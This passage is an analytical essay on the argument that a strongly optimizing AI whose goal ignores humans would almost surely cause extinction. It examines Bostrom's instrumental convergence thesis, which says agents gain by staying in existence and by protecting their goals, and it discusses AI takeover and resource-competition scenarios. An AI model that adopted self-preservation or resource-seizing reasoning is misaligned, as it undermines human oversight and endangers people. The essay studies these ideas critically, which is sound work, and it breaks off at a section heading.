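# The argument that strongly optimized outcomes rarely leave room for humans

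## What the argument says

Researchers who study artificial intelligence use the word *optimizer* for anything that steers the world toward outcomes high on some ranking, whether a machine, a person or natural selection. One of their oldest arguments about very strong optimizers starts from the premise that humans could live in very few of the ways the world could turn out. A strong optimizer will bring about one of the few outcomes its goal picks out, and unless that goal has to do with humans, there is no reason for those outcomes to be ones humans could live in. The argument concludes that humans would almost never survive. Writers have put it in several forms since 2008, not all of which rest on the same premises.

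The stock example is a machine that maximizes paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists it alongside a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimal places of pi forever. Suppose that nobody can stop the pi machine any more and that it can rebuild the surface of the Earth. Its score is the number of digits it has calculated, and more processors, more power stations and better cooling all raise that score. Machinery eventually replaces fields and cities, and the air changes to whatever temperature and composition suits the machinery. Killing people is never part of the machine's goal. A world with people in it scores the same as a world without them if both contain the same number of digits, but the worlds with the most digits seem to have no people in them.

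### Outcomes, targets and measures

An *outcome* is a complete way the world could turn out, described at some chosen level of detail. The description might give the position of every atom, or only the climate and a list of the species still alive. The *outcome space* is the set of all outcomes under consideration. An optimizer's *target* is its ranking of those outcomes, or its utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The pi machine's target gives each outcome the number of digits of pi in it.

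Calling a set of outcomes small requires a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size or a probability to each set. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to spread this vocabulary, uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms make a car. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) says to put a measure on the space of states, or simply to count the states if they are discrete. Choosing a measure is harder than the example suggests, because the result depends on the choice. A measure that weighted arrangements of atoms by how often Toyota factories produce them would assign nearly all of the space to cars. In its simplest form, the argument relies on what can be called the *uniform-volume picture*, the assumption that a target is equally likely to lie in any of several equal volumes of outcome space.

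The *target region* is the set of outcomes that rank at least as high under the target as the one the optimizer achieves. The smaller the region's share of the outcome space, the stronger the optimization. Yudkowsky expresses that share in bits.

The *survivable set* contains the outcomes in which humans remain alive, whether or not they live well. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a powerful machine whose goal is to satisfy human desires as fully as possible. The machine might rewire people to feel perfectly satisfied lying quietly on the ground, because that could be easier than building the world they now want. Most readers would call that future a catastrophe, but it still belongs to the survivable set. The distinction between surviving and living well matters because Yudkowsky has also made a related claim about value. In *Value is Fragile*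 he writes that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth", which could be true even of a world with billions of living people.

A target *names humans* when its best outcomes contain living humans because the target assigns them value, directly or under some description. Mentioning humans is not enough. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine whose final goal is to minimize human suffering would apparently look for a painless way to kill everyone, since there is no human suffering without humans.

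### The premises

With these terms in place the argument takes four lines.

P1. Survivable outcomes are a tiny share of outcome space.

P2. A strong optimizer brings about an outcome in a small region that its target fixes.

P3. Unless the target names humans, that region lies no nearer to the survivable set than chance would put it.

Conclusion. When the target of a strong optimizer does not name humans, humans almost never survive.

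To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the outcome space contains ten billion outcomes of equal size, and humans survive in ten thousand of them, or one in a million. The optimizer steers into a target region of a hundred outcomes. By P3, survivable outcomes are as common in that region as in the whole space, so the region contains on average 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001 survivable outcomes. The chance that it contains any at all is therefore at most one in ten thousand. The chance that humans survive the outcome the optimizer actually reaches is one in a million.

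If the optimizer is stronger, so that its region shrinks to a single outcome, the chance of survival is still one in a million. That chance equals the survivable share from P1, regardless of the optimizer's strength.

P2 claims that a strong optimizer pushes the world off its current course, so that the optimizer's target, rather than the starting point, determines the outcome. The argument needs this premise because humans are alive today, and without an optimizer the world would probably continue for a good while with humans in it. An optimizer too weak to change that course leaves people alive whatever its target is. One can accept P2 without knowing how the optimizer works. In Yudkowsky's example, an opponent of the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than he can predict its moves.

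The argument depends mostly on P3, which uses the word "chance" and so needs a second measure. P1 needs a way to measure the size of sets of outcomes, while P3 also needs a way to measure how likely an optimizer is to have a given target. The best outcomes for any one target either contain humans or do not, so the chance in P3 applies to targets as a group. It supports confidence about a machine whose target nobody knows. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the case for AI catastrophe and its critics, defends this kind of confidence by comparing it to a lottery, where a ticket holder doesn't know which number will come up but can still be nearly sure of losing. However, lottery organizers deliberately make every number equally likely. Nobody has done the same for the targets of AI systems, so the comparison holds only if the process that produces those targets behaves like a lottery draw anyway.

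P3 can also fail in either direction. A machine might have the target of keeping the Earth's air and temperature exactly as they were in 1900. That target does not mention humans, but its best outcomes lie much nearer to the survivable set than a random draw would. The best outcomes for the pi machine probably lie further away than a random draw, because the machine can use everything people live on.

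### Counting and competition

That last thought leads to a different argument with the same conclusion, the *competition version*. The *counting version* consists of P1 to P3 and a measure. In the competition version, humans die because the best outcome for the target uses up what they need. The target's score keeps rising as more matter and energy go into it. Humans are made of matter and energy and need both to live. Some other arrangement of the same resources scores higher than humans do, so the highest-scoring outcome contains that arrangement and no humans.

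This reasoning does not depend on how many outcomes are survivable. Suppose humans could live in nine-tenths of all outcomes. The counting version would then imply that people usually survive the pi machine. On the competition version they still die, because the machine's best outcomes all lie in the remaining tenth.

Yudkowsky gave an example of such a gain in a follow-up Q&A with the podcast Bankless. An AI that consumes all the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface as it leaves can colonize the universe slightly earlier. The gain is small, but a pure maximizer of something unrelated to humans has no reason to forgo it. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a fanciful case with the same structure. An all-powerful genie, told to maximize pleasure, harvests every available resource and fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each running in an endless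 loop, since the same atoms would produce less pleasure as human bodies.

The competition version also has weak points. It assumes a target for which more resources always help and an optimizer that pushes nearly to the maximum. A machine whose target is "one paperclip on this desk by noon", and which can stop once the clip is there, competes with humanity for only a gram of wire. By P1 most outcomes contain no living humans, and presumably most outcomes with a paperclip on the desk contain none either, so the counting version, applied mechanically, predicts that this task ends in human extinction. Hardly anyone would accept that prediction. The optimizer starts from a world with people in it, and the shortest way to the paperclip leaves them alive.

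Authors often give both versions together. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares first give the counting version, writing that the scenarios in which an AI does "literally anything else" far outnumber those in which it creates a thriving society of humans. Two sentences later they give the competition version, writing that an AI would keep humanity only if humans were the best way to achieve one of its preferences. A reader who finds the competition version convincing may wrongly treat it as support for the counting version.

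### Two theses that are not the argument

Bostrom's paper is also the source of two theses that people regularly mistake for this argument. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, a brilliant pi machine could exist, and so could a brilliant machine devoted to human welfare, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely either is. Bostrom notes that an agent's behaviour can still be predicted. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and if they copied the agent from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Either fact would be a reason to reject P3 for that agent, so a person can hold the orthogonality thesis and deny P3 without contradiction.

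The *instrumental convergence thesis* is about the means agents use to reach their goals. Bostrom writes that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal that reaches into the future usually has reason to stay in existence and to prevent changes to its final goals. People often extend the point to power and resources, but an agent could gather all the power in the world and use it to keep people safe. The competition version of the argument starts from the idea that resources help with most goals and adds the claim that humans lose as a result. The counting version does not depend on the thesis.

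### Who has made it

The parts of the argument had been published by 2008, though not in one text. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* has an epigraph from the biologist Richard Dawkins on how many more ways there are of being dead than alive, and it describes a mind as hitting a tiny target in a huge space. It does not count the outcomes that humans would survive. His 2008 chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* is closer to the competition version. In it, an AI with molecular nanotechnology rearranges the matter of the solar system to suit its target, and people die unless the target takes account of what happens to them. By 2013 he was applying the counting argument to possible goals. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, quotes him on a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function", which he expected to do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy.

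Muehlhauser and Helm, writing in 2012 for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, preferred "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence" because people associate the word "intelligence" with modesty and honesty. They wrote that the power of a superoptimizer built to make paperclips gives no reason to predict that it will one day treat some number of paperclips as enough. Their case rests on the machine's power and the difficulty of specifying human values, and does not involve counting possible outcomes.

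Critch and Krueger (2020) give the clearest academic statement of the counting version in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They define a *prepotent* AI as one that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of humans could stop. Because human bodies need very specific physical conditions, they expect an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to be deadly for the same reason that an arbitrarily generated planet would be. They credit the general conclusion to Yudkowsky, Shulman, Shanahan and Bostrom. But they concede that the actual chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, which human effort can change. The planet comparison leaves out this effort, since an AI's builders may have worked mainly on keeping the Earth habitable for humans.

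Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in 2025. In the supplement to *Its Favorite Things*, the fifth chapter of their book, they make two central points. Humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about humans even a little. The companion page *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* develops the first point at length without counting outcomes.

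The main critics are Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Gyges. Belrose and Pope reject counting arguments because training does not pick goals at random. Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist case against evolution.

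## How optimization is measured by the size of the region it hits

P2 links an optimizer's strength to the smallness of its target region, and Yudkowsky's measure from 2008 turns that link into a number.

### The definition

Yudkowsky gave the recipe in *Optimization* and restated it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the outcomes, add up the measure of the target region, including the achieved outcome itself, and divide by the measure of the whole space. The result is the chance that a random draw from the space would have done at least as well, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits:

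bits of optimization = −log2 (size of target region ÷ size of outcome space)

Suppose there are eight equally weighted outcomes and the optimizer achieves the second best. Two outcomes rank at least that high, so the target region fills 2/8 = 1/4 of the space, which corresponds to −log2(1/4) = 2 bits of optimization. Achieving the best outcome would be 3 bits, and achieving the worst would be 0, since any random draw does at least as well. Each additional bit halves the region, so twenty bits correspond to about one millionth of the space.

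If the result of the optimizer's action is uncertain, one can average the bits over the possible outcomes. Among eight outcomes, the best scores 3 bits and the second-best scores 2, so an action with an even chance of either scores 2.5 bits.

The definition uses only the order of the outcomes. The second best of three gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several attempts to fix this with utilities. Doubling every number in a utility function, or adding five to each, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so a sensible measure of strength should not change either. Measuring each utility from the worst outcome upward solves that problem, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening.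 Alex Altair had encountered similar problems in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), where he looked for formal versions of what he considered an informal proposal. For the extinction argument, the order is enough to determine which outcomes belong to the target region, but not how much an optimizer would lose by settling for a slightly lower-ranked outcome with people in it.

The definition also takes the ranking as given, but for most real systems nobody has a list of preferences to look up. The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Optimization* that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences unless we narrow down the possible ones beforehand. For example, any string produced by thirty coin flips ranks first for a mind that wanted exactly that string, so under that ranking the flips count as thirty bits of optimization.

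Yudkowsky's answer was that calling something an optimizer is worthwhile when stating its goal and power shortens the total description of what it does. "Deep Blue wants to win at chess" is short and predicts the result of many games. Stating which string the coin supposedly wanted takes as long as writing out the string. The same test applies to P2. If someone chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome, a high score is not evidence of optimization. If nobody knows an AI's target, P2 predicts only that the world will end up in some small region.

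Even with a known ranking, inferring an optimizer from the number of bits requires care. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied with a counterexample. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

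### Small compared with what

The number of bits depends on the measure as well as the outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with a *default distribution*, the probability of each outcome if the optimizer does not act or takes some default action. An outcome then scores two bits if the default chance of doing at least as well was one in four.

Suppose a garden can end the summer in eight possible states and the gardener achieves the second best. Counting states gives 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight are at least that good. For the same garden and the same ranking by the gardener, using probabilities instead gives 1 bit if neglected gardens in that climate end up in one of the two best states half the time, and 10 bits if they do so once in 1,024 summers.

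For physical outcomes, the two measures can differ enormously. Suppose a machine's target is that the Moon stay in its orbit. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the solar system's atoms contain a Moon in orbit, so the machine gets a huge score on the uniform-volume measure even though it does nothing. Relative to the default distribution, it scores practically zero, because the Moon would have stayed in orbit anyway. P2 requires strength in the second sense, because a high uniform-volume score is no evidence that anything changed the course of events.

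Yudkowsky's texts contain both readings. In *Optimization* he divides by the total volume of the state space, and he warns a critic in the comments that using any measure other than the equiprobable one means "bringing your own intelligence into the problem". In *Measuring Optimization Power* the number represents how improbable the event is "in the absence of optimization", relative to a prior measure of the unoptimized probabilities. The two readings may roughly agree for a random heap of atoms, but they differ for a planet that already has people on it. Someone who counts arrangements for P1 and uses the default distribution for P2 has changed measures partway through the argument.

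Specifying the default distribution is hard too. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by your own ranking and one that gives you a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but by Yudkowsky's measure pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power. The commenter also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution can account for this difference, since tacos seldom turn up by themselves in a desert, but the commenter thought that working out such a distribution was "the entire problem". To know what is likely by default, one must already know what makes some things harder to bring about than others.

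Another commenter objected to making the score depend on anyone's beliefs. A programmer who knows exactly what result her algorithm will produce isn't surprised by it, so the algorithm would seem to stop being an optimizer once she understands it. A defender of the measure replied that what counts is how surprised she would be if she assumed no optimizer was present, whatever she actually believes. I see no logical flaw in this reply, but she still has to decide what the world would look like without the optimizer.

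If the optimizer is an AI in a data centre, someone measuring its optimization might assume that without the AI the building would stand idle, or that it would run another company's software. These two defaults can give different scores.

The target region also depends on when the state of the world is ranked, and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that someone has to choose that moment. If a process runs for a fixed number of steps, the last step is a natural choice. If it has no end, one has to combine the rankings of all the states along the way. An AI that leaves people alone for fifty years and then paves over the farmland would have a different target region depending on whether the world is ranked before or after the paving.

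### Effort, resources and the size of the problem

Other critics accepted the measure but said the result should not be called "power". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in a comment on *Optimization* that the size of a target does not show how hard it is to hit. If a huge space slopes smoothly toward its best point, a very simple program can follow the slope there. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a misleading one. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. Adding dimensions or widening the range can make the space arbitrarily large without making the task harder.

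*How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, includes an example in which an easy task and a hard one score the same number of bits. In the easy task, a program must find the number that, added to a given number, produces a required total, which takes one subtraction. In the hard task, it must find values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. A pocket calculator then scores as many bits on the first task as a revolutionary algorithm does on the second.

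Yudkowsky replied to Legg that difficulty and optimization power are different quantities. People regulate their heartbeat without feeling any effort, but the brainstem is still holding the body within a narrow range of states. Once Deep Blue's programmers had finished their work, they could win games by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization power relative to the resources used. By that standard, evolution is powerful but stupid, because it needs millions of species and vast amounts of time to achieve what engineers do with far less.

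Legg disagreed with Yudkowsky that the number was a way "to quantify the power of a mind". He answered that a very simple algorithm on very modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense, and he thought only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could deny this. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on another. If every possible problem counted equally, no search method would beat any other on average, and the size of the target would be a fair guide to the work required. But the problems people care about have structure, and some methods exploit it much better than others.

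Legg is right that bits do not measure intelligence, but P2 does not depend on their doing so. A machine that wiped out humanity would be just as deadly whether it found its plan by brilliant reasoning or because the plan was easy to find. Legg's objection does block a defender of P2 who might want to infer a high score in one space from a high score in another. The evidence for that inference is weak, because a program that scores a hundred bits on a smooth mathematical problem may score almost none when it has to steer a world full of obstacles and opponents. Yudkowsky seems to have seen that a high score was not enough, since he wrote that he would call a process an optimizer only if it reached the same goal from many starting points and under many conditions.

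Tim Tyler objected under *Optimization* that if the measure ignores time and the number of attempts, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn. In the 2012 discussion, a defender replied that the measure already accounts for resources because it scores the outcome the system achieves. For example, an AI that somebody will destroy in a year unless it produces results gains nothing from an exhaustive search that would take a million years. The critic conceded that the objection was "largely ineffectual", but insisted that someone still has to specify the resources, since ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores. The defender agreed that the score should apply to a whole system, including its hardware and the power available to it. The whole system is the right unit for P2, because what happens to people depends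 on everything the system can do.

Tyler also objected that the score seems to depend on the size of the problem more than on anything else. A clerk who fetches the first file from a cabinet of eight scores 3 bits. If the cabinet holds 1,024 files, the same clerk scores 10 bits, although the first file is in the same place. If the outcome space contains every arrangement of the atoms on Earth, making breakfast scores an enormous number of bits. Scores can therefore compare optimizers only within one outcome space and under one measure. No fixed number of bits makes an optimizer strong in P2's sense for every choice of outcome space.

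*How to measure optimisation power* opens with the further worry that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only marginally better, and that such an AI would be nothing to fear. One reply was that the measure is still correct, and the gain is small because the universe doesn't allow much improvement in that direction. That is fair, but it doesn't address the point about danger. Many more bits can mean only a slight gain for the optimizer, and the effect on everyone else depends on which outcomes the optimizer selects.

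By 2014 the measure still had no settled formal version. *What is optimization power, formally?* reports searching the index of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finding no real definition of the term. Its author was also surprised that the debate made no use of computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work a problem requires. A critic of Yudkowsky's measure replied that optimization power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", if not taken too literally. Yudkowsky had written that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal domains. This does not undermine P2, which requires a strong optimizer to hit a small region reliably but does not require the region's size to be known exactly.

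### Size without location

Bits measure the size of the target region but not where it lies. Two twenty-bit optimizers can steer into regions that share no outcomes. In the earlier example with ten billion outcomes, the chance of survival was the same for a region of a hundred outcomes as for a region of one. The following calculation, an original illustration with invented numbers, shows why the chance stayed the same and what stronger optimization changes instead.

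Suppose the world consists of 100 switches, each either on or off, and all 2^100 possible settings have equal weight. Humans survive only if thirty particular switches are on, so 2^70 settings are survivable, a share of 2^-30 (about one in a billion). The optimizer's target specifies the positions of k switches and leaves the rest free. All settings that match the target rank equally highest and make up 2^-k of the space, so an optimizer that reaches one of them has exerted k bits of optimization.

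Suppose a coin toss determines each position that the target specifies, so that the region is placed at random. Suppose also that the target specifies positions for the seventy switches unrelated to people first, and for humanity's thirty only when those run out. After the optimizer has set its k switches, further coin tosses determine the rest.

Each of humanity's thirty switches is set by a coin toss, either when the target is drawn up or after the optimizer has finished, so each is on with probability one half. The chance that all thirty are on is 2^-30 for any k, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer's strength.

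The number of survivable outcomes in the target region does depend on k. The region contains 2^(100−k) outcomes, and on average a share of 2^-30 of them are survivable, so the expected number is 2^(70−k).

| Bits exerted (k) | Outcomes in the target region | Expected survivable outcomes in it | Chance that humans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^80 | 2^50, about a quadrillion | 2^-30 |
| 50 | 2^50 | 2^20, about a million | 2^-30 |
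| 70 | 2^30 | 1 | 2^-30 |
| 80 | 2^20 | 2^-10, about 0.001 | 2^-30 |
| 100 | 1 | 2^-30 | 2^-30 |

Up to 70 bits, the region always contains survivable outcomes. At 80 bits, the target must fix the positions of ten of humanity's switches. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024, it fixes at least one of them to off, so the region contains no survivable outcome. In the remaining case, the region contains exactly one, among about a million others. In this setup, increasing the strength beyond 70 bits makes the region less likely to contain any survivable outcome, but averaged over possible targets, it doesn't change the chance that a random member of the region is survivable.

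After a 20-bit optimizer has finished, someone could turn on all thirty of humanity's switches and the optimizer's target would still be met. After an 80-bit optimizer has finished, turning them all on would almost always undo part of its target. The chance of 2^-30 assumes that nobody turns the switches on afterwards and that coin flips settle the switches the optimizer leaves alone. In the actual world, humanity's switches are already on and might stay on.

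The order in which the target fixes the switches also matters. If it had started with humanity's thirty, the first bit would have removed every survivable outcome from the region half the time. Averaged over all the coin tosses, the chance of survival would still have been 2^-30.

That average also hides a change in what survival depends on. In the original setup, a 20-bit optimizer leaves people with a one-in-a-billion chance whichever target it has. With a 100-bit optimizer, survival depends entirely on the target. About one target in a billion guarantees that people live, and the rest guarantee that they die. A designer's influence over the target would therefore matter far more with the stronger optimizer, and even a 30-bit optimizer could save everyone if its target required humanity's thirty switches to be on. The cancellation holds only because coin flips, rather than a designer, determine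 the required positions, as P3 assumes.

In the competition version, whether humans survive depends on the optimizer's strength. Suppose humanity's switches start on and stay on unless something flips them, and turning any of them off frees a little power the optimizer can use. An optimizer that can set only the other seventy switches leaves everyone alive, but one that can also set one of humanity's switches turns it off, which kills everyone.

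## How small the survivable share is, and a share of what

In the example with a hundred switches, humans survived in about one setting in a billion by stipulation. For the real Earth, P1 needs a reason to think that survivable outcomes are rare, and it needs a measure, since "rare" means a small share of something. The reason comes from human biology and is fairly easy to accept, but most of the difficulty is with the measure.

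### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger list seven physical features of our surroundings that would kill us if they changed significantly: oxygen in the air, liquid water, the absence of compounds that are noxious to breathe or drink, the level of radiation, air pressure, temperature, and a supply of complex food that we can digest. Machines can tolerate a much wider range of conditions. Engineers already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, while humans can visit such places only if machines keep conditions safe for them. An AI could therefore change the Earth a great deal before damaging its own hardware.

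Critch and Krueger allow that the first changes made by a prepotent AI, which humans by definition cannot stop, might not kill anyone. But many kinds of change, if they keep compounding, eventually cross one of the limits that human life depends on. Human industry has become capable of destroying the species as a side effect, and an AI could cause more kinds of change, faster. Any particular route to extinction may be unlikely, but Critch and Krueger think extinction by some route is much more likely, because human survival depends on so many conditions.

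The point about compounding does not depend on counting outcomes. If the Earth's average temperature rose by a tenth of a degree every year, it would go from 15 to 55 °C in four centuries, whatever share of all possible temperatures humans can survive. The prediction does depend on the warming continuing, and an AI whose machinery runs best at 20 °C would have a reason to halt it.

The argument includes a comparison between AI systems and an arbitrarily generated planet, which would probably kill us, since people could live unprotected on only one of the eight planets in the solar system. But astronomers can study how planets form, so "arbitrarily generated" has a fairly definite meaning for planets that it lacks for AI systems.

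Critch and Krueger themselves raise the obvious objection that the conditions for human life might be easy to maintain, since they have lasted as long as humanity has. They concede that the answer depends on the distribution from which the AI is drawn, and so on human effort. They leave open how much effort would be enough, and the research they cite is divided. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that we should expect catastrophes in tightly coupled complex systems, while studies of highly reliable organizations suggest that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident.

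The boxed summary of their argument opens with P1, "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity." From this they infer that a prepotent AI deployed without any effort to make it safe will probably bring about an unsurvivable state. The inference is sound only if the AI's chance of bringing about an unsurvivable state roughly matches the share of potential states that are unsurvivable. By their own account, the actual probabilities could be quite different, so extinction could still be unlikely even if P1 is true.

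### Multiplying the conditions

The list of seven conditions invites a calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition holds in 2% of outcomes and that the conditions are independent, so that knowing one holds makes the others no likelier. All seven then hold in

0.02^7 = 1.28 × 10^-12

of outcomes, or about 1.3 in a trillion. The multiplication does most of the work here. Even if each condition held in half of all outcomes, all seven would hold in only one outcome in 128.

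But the conditions are not independent. Water is liquid only within certain ranges of temperature and pressure. Plants and algae make the oxygen we breathe and most of the food we eat, and they too need water and moderate temperatures. Some of the oxygen becomes ozone, which screens out ultraviolet radiation. All seven conditions also have a common cause, because they hold together on an Earth whose surface nobody has rebuilt.

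Suppose instead that in 1.9% of outcomes the optimizer leaves the Earth alone and all seven conditions hold. In the other 98.1% it rebuilds the surface, and each condition holds only by luck, independently of the rest, in about one outcome in a thousand. Each condition still holds in 2% of all outcomes, but all seven now hold together in 1.9%, roughly fifteen billion times the share in the first calculation. If we know only that each condition holds in 2% of outcomes, the share in which all of them hold could be anything from zero to 2%.

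A share of 1.9% is still small, so P1 holds after the correction, but for a different reason. Adding conditions to the list no longer makes the share smaller, because an Earth left alone meets the added conditions too. The share now depends on how often optimizers leave the Earth alone, which can't be inferred from the fragility of the human body. If they did so in 60% of outcomes, humans would survive in at least 60% of outcomes, however fragile they are.

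The shared cause weakens Critch and Krueger's point about the many routes to extinction in the same way. Suppose each of the seven conditions has a 90% chance of lasting. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them last is 48%. If they can only fail all at once, it is 90%. In the worst case, where no two ever fail together, it is 30%.

The survivable share also depends on where the conditions have to hold. The survivable set includes an outcome in which a few thousand people live in sealed shelters on an otherwise ruined planet. All seven conditions hold inside the shelters, but a count based on the average state of the atmosphere would classify this outcome as unsurvivable.

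### Why equal volume needs coordinates

The 2% figure was invented. To replace it with a real one, we would have to say what it is a share of. The uniform-volume picture treats equal volumes of outcome space as equally likely, and the usual justification is the *principle of indifference*. Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, said roughly that if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives over another, they are equally probable relative to what we know.

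The shape of a fair die and the way people roll it give us a positive reason to assign equal probabilities to its faces. As Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*, the principle of indifference drops the need for such a reason, so we assign equal probabilities whenever we have no reason to favour any alternative. Keynes warned that this leads to contradictions. If we have not seen a book's cover, we have no more reason to think it red than not red, so the probability of red is one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a probability of one half, and the three probabilities add up to more than one. A person who says that humans have an even chance of survival because they will either survive or not is making the same mistake.

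A natural fix is to apply the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities. Two coins can show no heads, one head or two, but "one head" covers two cases, so there are four cases and each gets a probability of a quarter. The counting version of the argument relies on the same fix. It divides the space into complete outcomes, and there are many more ways for humans to be dead than alive.

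Norton doubts that the repair works in general. The four cases are equally likely if somebody tossed the coins fairly, but two coins in a collector's display may well be there to show both sides. Many quantities also have no finest division. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, and any interval of wavelengths divides into smaller ones without end. If we give equal probability to equal intervals of wavelength, 400–500 is as likely as 600–700. If we instead describe the same light by its frequency and give equal probability to equal intervals of that, the first range is more than twice as likely as the second.

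Limiting the count to finitely many cases doesn't determine the share either, because someone still has to choose the cases. Suppose we describe outcomes only by listing the species still alive. With ten million species, there are 2^10,000,000 possible lists, and humans appear on half of them, so the survivable share would be 50%. Nobody should take that figure seriously, since it treats the survival of lions as unrelated to the survival of everything lions eat. But rejecting it requires knowledge about how the world works, which the principle of indifference was supposed to do without.

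The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a compact example of the problem with continuous quantities. *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*, a blog post that disputes the paradox, uses it as a test case. A factory makes cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long, and we want the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less. An even spread over edge length gives 1/2. An even spread over face area, which ranges from 0 to 4 square centimetres, gives 1/4, because the smaller cubes have faces of at most 1 square centimetre. An even spread over volume, which ranges from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8. The cubes are the same in all three calculations. We could equally use an even spread over the tenth power of the edge, which gives about 0.1%, or over its tenth root, which gives 93%.

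The best-known case dates from 1888, when the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle. He asked how likely a randomly chosen chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose its direction at random. The chord is longer if it passes through the triangle, which a third of the directions do. The answer is 1/3.
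- Choose a radius and then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

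Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong, because the question was badly posed. Shackel explains in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that when there is a continuum of possibilities, we can't build up probabilities by treating them one at a time. We have to give equal probability to sets of equal size, so we need a measure of size before we can apply the principle. Unlike an interval of numbers, which has a length, a set of chords has no natural size, so each of the three methods pairs chords with angles, distances or points and measures the size of those sets instead. There are infinitely many such pairings. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) includes a proof that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference, which requires only that rotating the circle make no difference.

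As with the chords in Bertrand's puzzle, the size of a set of possible futures of the Earth depends on how we describe them. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* applies the puzzle to a theory on which a belief is justified if the process behind it yields enough true beliefs across possible worlds. It concludes that the required ratios can't be calculated consistently. The share of worlds in which humans survive is a ratio of the same kind.

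The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that the chord problem does have a single answer. He reasoned that because Bertrand did not specify the circle's position or size, the answer should stay the same if we move or enlarge the circle. He imagined tossing straws onto the circle and derived an answer of 1/2. Shackel replies that this solves the problem of the straws, and tossing straws is only one way of choosing chords. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) goes further and derives all three classical answers from the same symmetries that Jaynes used.

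In defence of the principle, *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that the problem has a unique solution if we pose it unambiguously and apply indifference at the level where the random choice happens. This may well be right, but it doesn't help the uniform-volume picture. If we knew how the process that produces powerful AI systems selects among the possibilities, we would use that knowledge instead of treating equal volumes as equally likely. Van Fraassen, whom Shackel quotes, similarly argued that the principle was meant to make an incompletely described problem definite, so showing that it works once somebody has completed the description doesn't defend it.

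Norton's solution is to stop representing complete ignorance by probabilities. If the evidence does not distinguish between possibilities, he gives all of them, including combinations of several, the same neutral degree of support. On this view, someone who knows nothing about an optimizer has no more support for "humans die" than for "humans survive", and can't conclude from ignorance that extinction is nearly certain, or that survival has an even chance. Belrose and Pope also call the principle of indifference invalid in general in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, although their main concern is with what training does.

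### How much the choice matters for temperature

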